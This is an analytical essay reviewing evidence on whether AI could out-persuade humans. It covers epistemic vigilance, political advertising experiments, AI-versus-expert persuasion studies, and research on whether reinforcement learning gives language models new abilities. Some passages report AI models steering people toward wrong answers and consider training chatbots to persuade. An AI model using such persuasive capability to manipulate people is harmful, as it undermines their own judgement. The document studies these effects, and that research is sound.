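In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. He reasons that communication could have evolved and lasted only if listeners benefited from it on average. If they had believed whatever they heard, speakers would have exploited them, and anyone who ignored speech altogether would have done better. Listeners must therefore have had ways of sorting good information from bad, which Mercier and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance. We compare what we hear with what we already believe, judge the reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent, has been right before and has an interest in misleading us. If a claim contradicts our beliefs and comes from a stranger with no good argument, we normally reject it.

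Mercier compares listeners to omnivores. An animal that eats only one kind of leaf needs little judgement about food, while one that eats almost anything has to be careful. In his account, humans likewise became both open to more kinds of information and more careful about it. He rejects the common picture of persuasion as an arms race, in which a clever enough attacker eventually gets through. If something disables people's more sophisticated checks, they should fall back on older, more conservative ones and so believe less. Mercier uses this reasoning against claims about brainwashing and subliminal influence. It would also count against any new tactic that is supposed to work by getting around people's judgement.

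He finds the same pattern in mass propaganda, which mostly succeeds when it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. One of his examples is Nazi radio propaganda, which increased hostility to Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired in places without one.

A related argument from the online debate is that evolution should have made humans good at persuasion but left them poor at mathematics, because persuading others has helped people survive and have children for as long as they have lived in groups, while mathematics hardly has. Machines should therefore surpass us in mathematics long before they do in persuasion. The person who made this argument wasn't sure of it, because language models already wrote good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and good comments for ChangeMyView. Someone else replied that ChangeMyView probably attracts people who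 expect careful reasoning, which is a different skill from raw persuasion. The original writer agreed, and added that such reasoning seemed very different from whatever Charles Manson used to build his cult.

Selection for persuasion need not have brought people close to the best possible methods. It favoured tactics that worked among a few dozen neighbours, who would remember being cheated, rather than tactics that only a huge number of conversations would reveal.

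Mercier's opponents can also reply that our vigilance developed among human speakers, so it may misjudge machines. Take visible effort. If you send someone a question and get 600 careful words back, you will probably conclude that they care about helping you, since few people would otherwise take the trouble. Suppose that half of the people who might answer really want to help, and that 60% of these write long replies, compared with 5% of the others. After a long reply, the probability that the writer wants to help is

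0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%.

A chatbot can produce 600 words with almost no effort, whether its developer wants to help you or sell you something. The length of its reply is therefore not evidence of either motive, and the probability remains 50%. Anyone who reads the reply as they would read a letter from a person trusts it far too much.

People may discount a chatbot's apparent effort when they know they are talking to a machine. They can learn to do this within years, much faster than they could evolve to, and most of us no longer feel flattered when an advertisement addresses us by name. Charities already fake effort by printing appeals in typefaces that imitate handwriting, and a chatbot does the same thing more cheaply. A new tactic would need to exploit some signal of honesty that people trust because no human has ever managed to fake it. Such signals may exist, but effort isn't one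 of them.

Of the four arguments, Mercier's comes closest to covering messages that nobody has tried, because it is about how listeners treat any claim. But it gives no estimate of how many points a persuader could gain. Vigilant listeners are also supposed to accept good arguments and trust reliable speakers, so if Mercier is right, a machine that knew a great deal and was usually correct might persuade people very effectively without bypassing their judgement.

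### Small measured effects

The sceptics' most concrete evidence comes from experiments on political campaigns, which spend heavily on persuasion and have strong reasons to do it well.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on how letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements affect Americans' choice of candidate. They added nine of their own with Working America, whose door-to-door canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. Nearly all of these experiments found no effect on whom people supported on election day.

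The results from the earlier experiments depend heavily on the kind of election and the timing:

| Setting | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
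| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means the campaign persuades about one voter in 800. Rival campaigns can't have hidden a larger effect by cancelling each other out, because they didn't know which voters were in the treatment group and so couldn't direct more of their response at them than at the control group.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what voters already know. Close to a general election, people have heard the main arguments from the media, and most of them vote by party label. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and ballot measures usually carry no party label, so arguments have more influence. Our city's vote on its centre would be closer to a ballot measure. The ceiling varies a lot with the setting, so we can't assume that a near-zero result in a presidential election applies to other questions.

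A small average effect could still hide a few very persuasive messages, or large effects on particular people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for both during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, they showed 34,000 Americans either real campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. Across 59 experiments with 49 campaign advertisements, the average effect on a candidate's favourability was 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

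The advertisements also differed little in effectiveness. Coppock and his colleagues estimated that the true effects on favourability had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across experiments. Effects did not differ greatly by whether an advertisement attacked or praised, who paid for it, or which party the viewer supported. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* gives the largest weekly estimate as 0.432, correcting a higher figure in the original article. With about a thousand people a week divided among several groups, chance alone will produce some estimates that look large.

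These experiments measured the effect of adding one advertisement to a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands, and a whole campaign could have a larger effect. But Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment that compared election results in different precincts instead of using surveys. The advertisements were shown more than 1.1 million times, and their effect on the Democratic share of the vote was still small.

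For AI, the closest equivalent is a study of whether larger models are more persuasive, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In April and May 2024, the researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading models of the time. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 adults to read one AI message, one human message or nothing.

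A message from a model of average size moved people 5.77 points. Larger models did better, but by less and less, and none was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. The best-fitting curve implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than one point over one with 300 billion. Another curve, which fitted less well, implied that further growth could add up to five points.

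The larger models' advantage seems to have come mostly from basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues scored whether each message was readable, stuck to the subject and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference to persuasiveness. The best models already had full marks, so they could not become more persuasive by improving their score. The researchers cautioned that they had not designed the study to test this explanation.

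All these results describe messages that people, or models trained to imitate them, happened to write. Kalla and Broockman note that campaigns might still develop more effective messages. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of roughly 12 points for single messages, but they did not train their models to persuade, and they say such training could raise the ceiling.

Their sample also can't rule out rare, extraordinary messages. Even if none of the 720 messages was extraordinary, up to about 0.4% of the messages that such models write could be, with 95% confidence, or about 4,000 in a million. Each message had at most 36 readers on average, so the study could also easily have missed a very good message in its own sample.

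The variation between messages gives a rough idea of what selection could achieve. In the same study, the effects of different messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. If the effects follow a bell curve and somebody could measure each one perfectly, the best of ten messages would move people about 11 points, the best of a hundred about 14, and the best of a million about 22. But 720 messages provide almost no evidence about the far end of the curve, and the real maximum may well be far below 22. A sceptic needs to know that maximum, which these experiments can't establish. Even the best of a million messages could be an unusually good example of a familiar kind of argument.

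Selecting the best advertisement would help less in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's study. By the same calculation, the best of their 49 advertisements has an estimated effect of about 0.2 points on the favourability scale, equivalent to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Professional advertisers working for rival campaigns had produced advertisements with very similar effects, which suggests that choosing among more of the same kind wouldn't achieve much.

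Early in the campaign, however, Working America ran large experiments to see which voters its canvassers could persuade, and then concentrated on those groups. In one state, according to Kalla and Broockman, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. The method seems to work only in some elections, but where it did work, it revealed a substantial effect that experienced campaigners had missed, while canvassers were still having ordinary doorstep conversations about the candidates.

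## The case that AI can beat people without any new tactic

The first two positions disagree about whether strong undiscovered tactics exist. On a third view, AI doesn't need them to beat people. The facts, patience and ways of talking that persuade different people are spread across many campaigners, and no single campaigner has them all. A system that combined them and wrote at computer speed could beat any of those campaigners using only tactics that people already use.

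### Pooling human skill

One participant in the online debate about AI risk points to some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders whose effect on listeners looks almost like magic. None of them persuades everybody, but most of us are probably susceptible to someone. A system that could do what each of them does should therefore win over most people through ordinary talk.

Suppose our city has equal numbers of shopkeepers, parents and pensioners, and three campaigners who each get through to one group. The numbers are the points by which they move people towards a car-free centre:

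| Persuader | Shopkeepers | Parents | Pensioners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner A | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Campaigner B | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Campaigner C | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| System that combines all three | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The system doubles the best human average, although some human already achieves 12 points with every group.

This works only if the system can recognize which approach suits which resident, and if the approach still works when the system copies it. If pensioners listen to campaigner C because he was their doctor for thirty years, a chatbot that repeats his words will get less than 12 points. The experiments on tailored messages also give reason to doubt numbers like these, because a system gains little by switching between approaches if generic messages work about as well.

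Another version of the argument adds the advantages of being a machine. It imagines an AI that imitates the best human persuaders but also pays close attention to every signal from the listener, has unlimited time to think, knows a huge amount, can test replies on simulated people, and makes no mistakes out of anger. The writer who proposed this considers it absurd to think that humans are near the limit of persuasiveness, but admits that his attempts to convince people of this have failed.

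Others argue that we shouldn't assume the most successful leaders in history mark the limit of persuasion. Somebody in ancient Athens might have thought that nothing could get colder than the coldest day they had known, but absolute zero is far lower, and it took careful experiments to locate it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a more modest claim, that an AI could at least do whatever those leaders did, by choosing human proxies and helping them take over a country. One objection is that Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte had to work within limits set by other people. The paper replies that they still had enormous power.

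The sceptics' point about favourable circumstances applies here too, since an AI with all of Lenin's skill might still need a collapsing empire to succeed. Lenin also had an armed organization, and force doesn't count as persuasion.

### How an imitator can outplay the people it imitates

An imitator can also outperform the people it imitates by leaving out their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a view of the board, the rules or any reward for winning. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. With the right setting, the first two played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above another can expect to score about 95% against them.

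The setting is the "temperature", which controls how much a model varies its choices. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training games, and player i makes move a in position s with probability pᵢ(a|s). A perfect imitator learns the average:

p̄(a|s) = [p₁(a|s) + … + pₖ(a|s)] / k

If the model picks moves with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature changes this. In a language model, sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.2 turns these into about 92%, 7% and 1%. At a temperature close to zero, the model almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted, which removes their blunders when they blunder in different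 ways.

Zhang and colleagues compared the moves the 1000 model chose at a temperature near zero with those it chose at the normal temperature of one. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and most of the gain came from a few positions. At the lower temperature, the model chose the chess engine's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. But the model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did. The researchers think this is because its training games were less varied, so the players' mistakes didn't cancel out. They also stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

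A follow-up by some of the same researchers asked what else imitation can do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional facts and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on texts by simulated experts who each knew only some of them. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is the same voting effect as in chess. Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model can still learn the right answer if those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. For two experts a and b, the condition is that

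E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well each expert answers a question and g is the share of the training text on that question that comes from each. A model can also combine facts that no single expert holds together. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, it may work out the birthplace of the book's author.

For persuasion, pooling human text should make a model much better informed than any person, but only somewhat more skilful. Transport engineers write about junctions and shopkeepers write about deliveries, so a chatbot arguing about the city centre can draw on text that comes largely from people who know each subject. But the text doesn't record which campaign leaflets persuaded people. If most campaigners wrongly believe that statistics are more persuasive than stories, a low temperature will make the chatbot repeat their mistake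 every time.

### AI against expert persuaders

Four experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues directly tested whether AI beats good human persuaders. In 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026, a human or an AI tried to persuade one of 6,923 people, who did not know which they were talking to. Three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the pension age. In the fourth, the persuaders asked for money. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the policy experiments the researchers prompted them to persuade by providing information.

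The human persuaders were stronger than in most earlier research. One group was 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel. For a second group, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 panel members and invited roughly the top tenth back, of whom 87 took part. The third group was 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who earned £140 an hour and whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. Everyone except the ordinary panel members competed for a top prize of £1,000.

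| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who disagreed with the policy at the start or knew less about it. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with the AI, but the AI still led when the researchers assumed the worst-case effect of these dropouts.

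These are averages, and an exceptional individual might have matched the AI. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, with separate estimates for 43 debaters before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. Because most people had only 8 to 25 conversations, the method pulls each estimate towards the average for that person's group, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without this correction, three people came out significantly above the AI. If all 318 had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have come out significantly above it by chance.

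The true differences between people in the same group were also small, with a pooled standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The AI's result shows that the largest effect possible from 15 minutes of text on these issues must average at least 13 or 14 points, well above anything the champions achieved. The human results alone might have suggested that persuasion has a low skill ceiling and that these people were close to it.

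In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to an AI or a canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a team that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the first version of the paper, it raised 10.8 pence more per person than the canvassers (95% interval 6.4 to 15.1), with a higher share of people giving and a higher average gift. The researchers have since revised their donation estimates, and the AI is still ahead.

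Participants, including those who gave nothing, also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven of the mechanisms the researchers tracked, although its instructions mentioned only one. The AI may have used all seven, but people impressed by a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly, so the ratings don't show which mechanism led people to give.

### Testing the explanation

A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed in some conversations to test whether these differences explained its lead.

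Slowing the AI down was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average, M the model's average so far and p the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's target is

(E − p × M) / (1 − p).

For example, if debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

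Limited in this way, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same AI without limits. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation. They also thought it seemed more human.

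Across the experiment, groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. The logarithm of a group's average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect between groups (R² = 0.89). The fit was equally good for the human groups alone and slightly better for the AI groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans and unlimited AI did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

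These results fit the third position well. The AI's large advantage didn't hold in short messages, as it should have if it came from a new tactic, unless that tactic needed room or speed. The number of claims also explained the gap, whereas a new tactic should have left some of it unexplained. The AI seems to have won because it knew a great deal about every issue and could present it all before the other person lost interest. Good campaigners also use facts, but fewer of them. The facts didn't have to be right, because the count of checkable claims included false ones, and some of the models were much less accurate than the humans.

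Clark describes the limits on the AI as artificial constraints. He is right if the question is who will win in practice, since nobody who uses a chatbot to persuade people will make it type at a debater's speed. But the limited AI is better for testing whether AI has some special skill with words, and this evidence suggests that it doesn't.

The evidence about claims is weaker than the evidence for the tie, because the researchers never assigned the number of claims at random. Groups that made more claims also wrote more, and were mostly better prepared and had more to gain. The comparison included only four human groups, and with four points, chance alone produces a fit of 0.89 or better about 6% of the time.

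The debaters' figures also suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made about 12, so it should have beaten them comfortably if only the number of claims mattered, but it only matched them. When the researchers included these conversations in their adjustment, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or listened better.

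The limits on length and speed also changed several things at once. A 51-word message has less room for facts, but also less room for a long story or a careful answer to everything the other person said. If the AI had a new tactic that needed 200 words, the limit would have blocked it, and its effect would have been counted as an effect of information. A new tactic worth about a point would also fall within the margin of error.

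The main reason for caution is that the researchers only prompted the models and did no persuasion training of their own. The experiments show that AI can beat experts by familiar means, but not what a model would learn if it were trained on the results of its attempts to persuade. The experiments with models trained for persuasion address that question.

The reader's time also limits how much an AI can gain from speed alone. Six replies of 294 words make about 1,800 words, which take an ordinary reader more than seven minutes, or half of a typical conversation. The AI gained 4.2 points when its claims roughly tripled, from 12 to 37. If persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, another gain of that size would require tripling them again, to more than 110, which would take over twenty minutes to read at the same density. Most people would stop reading long before the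 end. The AI would then have to make better use of each sentence, and only at that point would it need the kind of discovery that the first position predicts.

The human persuaders also faced disadvantages that they wouldn't have in some real settings. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and the humans couldn't type while waiting for an answer. A campaign office with a file of prepared replies could send long, factual messages almost as fast as a chatbot. The persuaders were also talking to strangers. A neighbour may be able to persuade a resident with far fewer facts than a stranger would need, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage might not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

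### Does confidence explain it?

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human partners earned money when they succeeded. People followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9%. The gap was wider for wrong answers, which people accepted 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% from humans.

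In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it also did better than they did at persuading people to choose wrong answers. The follow-up included no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment.

To find out why Claude did better, Liu and colleagues counted words such as "completely" and "totally", which linguists call maximizers. They then used a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much more often Claude used these words than humans did by how much more often people went along with partners who used them. The product, about 1.5 percentage points, estimates how much of Claude's lead came from sounding certain. The researchers concluded that expressed conviction might partly explain the lead.

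Sounding certain is a very old tactic, so this explanation would also support the third position, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to sound more or less certain, and the analysis was exploratory. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. In the model that included several text features, certainty accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead and word count for 4.8. The researchers singled out certainty because the estimate for word count, though larger, was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, so its advantage in the quiz may have come from how much it wrote.

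Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the effect of conviction in their own, much longer conversations but did not find it. The two findings could both be right, because the tasks are so different. Someone who doesn't know which of two answers to a trivia question is correct may reasonably take confidence as a sign of knowledge. But most people already have a view on whether Britain should keep its monarchy, and they learn nothing new from a confident tone.

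### Can people copy it?

If the AI had a new tactic, people might be able to learn it, as Go players learned from superhuman programs. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. With it, they could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how much each had changed the other person's mind, and find out what the AI would have said at any point.

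Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made more claims, so they had evidently noticed what the AI was doing. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). They couldn't type five times as much, or learn all the information the AI could draw on about ten issues.

Eight hours is short compared with the years Go players spent studying their programs. But these were successful competitive debaters who had the AI's answers in front of them and a cash prize for improving. If those answers had contained a powerful, reusable trick, some of them should have found it. The result can't rule out a trick too subtle to notice or too difficult for a human to carry out.

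### How long the effect lasts

The fall in the AI's effect from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, comes from a follow-up survey in September 2026. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and about five for the third. The human persuaders' effect also faded substantially. When people in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, having talked to the AI no longer made a detectable difference to how much they gave. The researchers had not fixed the follow-up's analysis in advance by preregistering it, and the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

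A chatbot that talks to residents the evening before a vote on the city centre could therefore have a large effect, while the same conversations held the previous winter would have hardly any. An AI could also talk to residents again at almost no cost, which is another advantage that requires no new tactic. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future research test repeated conversations.

The quiz study gives some reason to doubt that the effects of repeated persuasion would simply add up. Claude was about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders on the first question, but its success then fell by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed level. Nearly all of the clear decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%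 otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference to how often people followed that persuader.

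## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the text a model learned from

The AI that beat the debaters and canvassers had not been trained on the results of its conversations. Whether such training could produce a new tactic depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to language models in general. Some researchers think it creates abilities the pretrained model lacked, while others think it only makes the model do more often what it already did occasionally.

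Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These experiments show what the training can do when the reward is almost perfect, which it isn't for persuasion because there is no answer key.

### The pass@k test

If training raises a model's success rate from 2% to 30%, the model may have learned something new, or it may just produce answers it could already reach more often. To find out which, researchers give both the pretrained model and the trained one many attempts at every problem. They then compare pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

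In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given attempt. Training raises the chance to 50% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Pretrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 50 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more reliable, but it can't solve any problem that the pretrained model couldn't. Solving problems on which the pretrained model failed 256 times would have been evidence of a new ability.

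To get a steadier estimate, researchers usually generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are right. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem. An output can therefore be new only relative to some number of attempts, and the two sides disagree about how rare an output can be for training to still find it. The earlier test of the front-door question also uses a fixed number of attempts, 10,000 conversations by the pretrained model.

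### Pretrained models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

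In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. On new problems of the same kind, the share it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. With three times as much training, pass@1 reached 28.3% and pass@256 fell to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the pretrained version of one model could solve 23. The version trained with reinforcement learning could solve 19, all of which the pretrained version could also solve.

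With hundreds of attempts, a model might get an answer right by luck. Yue and colleagues read the pretrained model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. For two problems, they also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the pretrained model, and found that they were the kind of solutions the pretrained model already tended to write.

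By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its pretrained version however many attempts each was allowed. So the small model could gain abilities that reinforcement learning had not given it.

Yue and colleagues suggest an explanation that also shows how this training differs from AlphaGo Zero's. A Go program can start with random moves and still win some games, but a language model needs pretraining to earn any reward, because random words almost never form a correct proof. The model then practises on its own outputs, so it mostly tries what pretraining made likely. The few attempts that stray further tend to be nonsense and earn no reward.

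Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the pretrained model solved 61.6% and the trained one 61.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes flatly that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities, because pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% in a 14-billion-parameter model. That is very weak evidence, since on a test of 30 problems the drop would be a difference of one problem.

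Zhang and colleagues also found that a small share of tokens (words or parts of words) accounted for most of the gain. They had the pretrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Just making the pretrained model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

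In the solutions to the hardest problems, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model's most noticeable habit was writing "Wait" before checking its work. When the researchers forced the pretrained model to write "Wait" at fixed points, its success rate fell from 10% to 4.5%, so the word helped only in the right places. A persuader trained on results might improve in the same way, through many small choices that look ordinary. Someone looking for a trick in its conversations might not find one, and a campaigner who copied its most noticeable phrases could become less persuasive.

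The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. Its lead over the pretrained model was not quite significant. Zhang and colleagues say these results don't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

### Getting started from zero

These results have a simple mechanical explanation. Popular training methods have the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compare each reward with the group's average:

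advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt and eight attempts per group, this would happen in more than 99.9% of groups.

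Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe* by adapting Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining text could not have contained the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

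The model made no progress when the researchers rewarded only complete solutions. They then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed, which raised the success rate slightly, but it stayed below 1% and soon stopped improving. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model had just enough successes to learn from. Its success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved all the test puzzles.

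This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can find methods that a pretrained model practically never produces. But all the puzzles were of one type, so the model may have needed only one key idea. In a separate programming task about bouncing balls, training helped with harder versions and with combinations of familiar features, but much less with problems that needed a different kind of solution.

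Other researchers trained for longer, using a 2025 reinforcement learning method called ProRL, which Sun and colleagues cite as evidence that training can extend what a model is able to solve. The gains they cite were on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. Both results therefore come from unfamiliar tasks that the model did badly on after pretraining, while Yue and colleagues mostly tested standard mathematics and programming.

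Reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can solve if the model first sees a few worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the pretrained models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new methods came partly from the teacher, and no teacher would be able to provide examples of a tactic that no human has used.

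Interaction with the outside world may help too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions that need two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Reinforcement learning raised the number of questions the model could solve within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 out of 100. The model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy trained on model answers to the same practice questions solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning version solved nine questions that this copy could not, and the copy solved one that the reinforcement-learning version could not.

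Zhai and colleagues describe this as a real expansion of ability. But they also found that training mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and that it improved the model's use of search results more than its choice of searches. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the debate is unresolved, but many now think the answer depends on the task, with training sharpening a model's choices where it already succeeds and perhaps bringing out something new where it is close to succeeding.

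### Combinations and inventions

A new ability may consist entirely of skills the model already had. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) examines a number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models reused smaller calculations to handle more numbers than they had practised with and to find solutions whose structure they had never seen in training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities in this sense, by making the steps reliable enough to chain together. A chain of five steps succeeds 8% of the time if each step works 60% of the time, and 77% of the time if each works 95% of the time.

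Practising skills separately may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models trained on individual skills did badly on tasks that combined them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained without a third of the basic skills recovered well after practising combinations that included the missing skills, but not after practising those skills in isolation.

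This supports the prediction that training a chatbot to persuade would find better combinations of familiar tactics. The chatbot would probably need to practise on whole conversations, because learning flattery and storytelling separately may not teach it when to switch between them.

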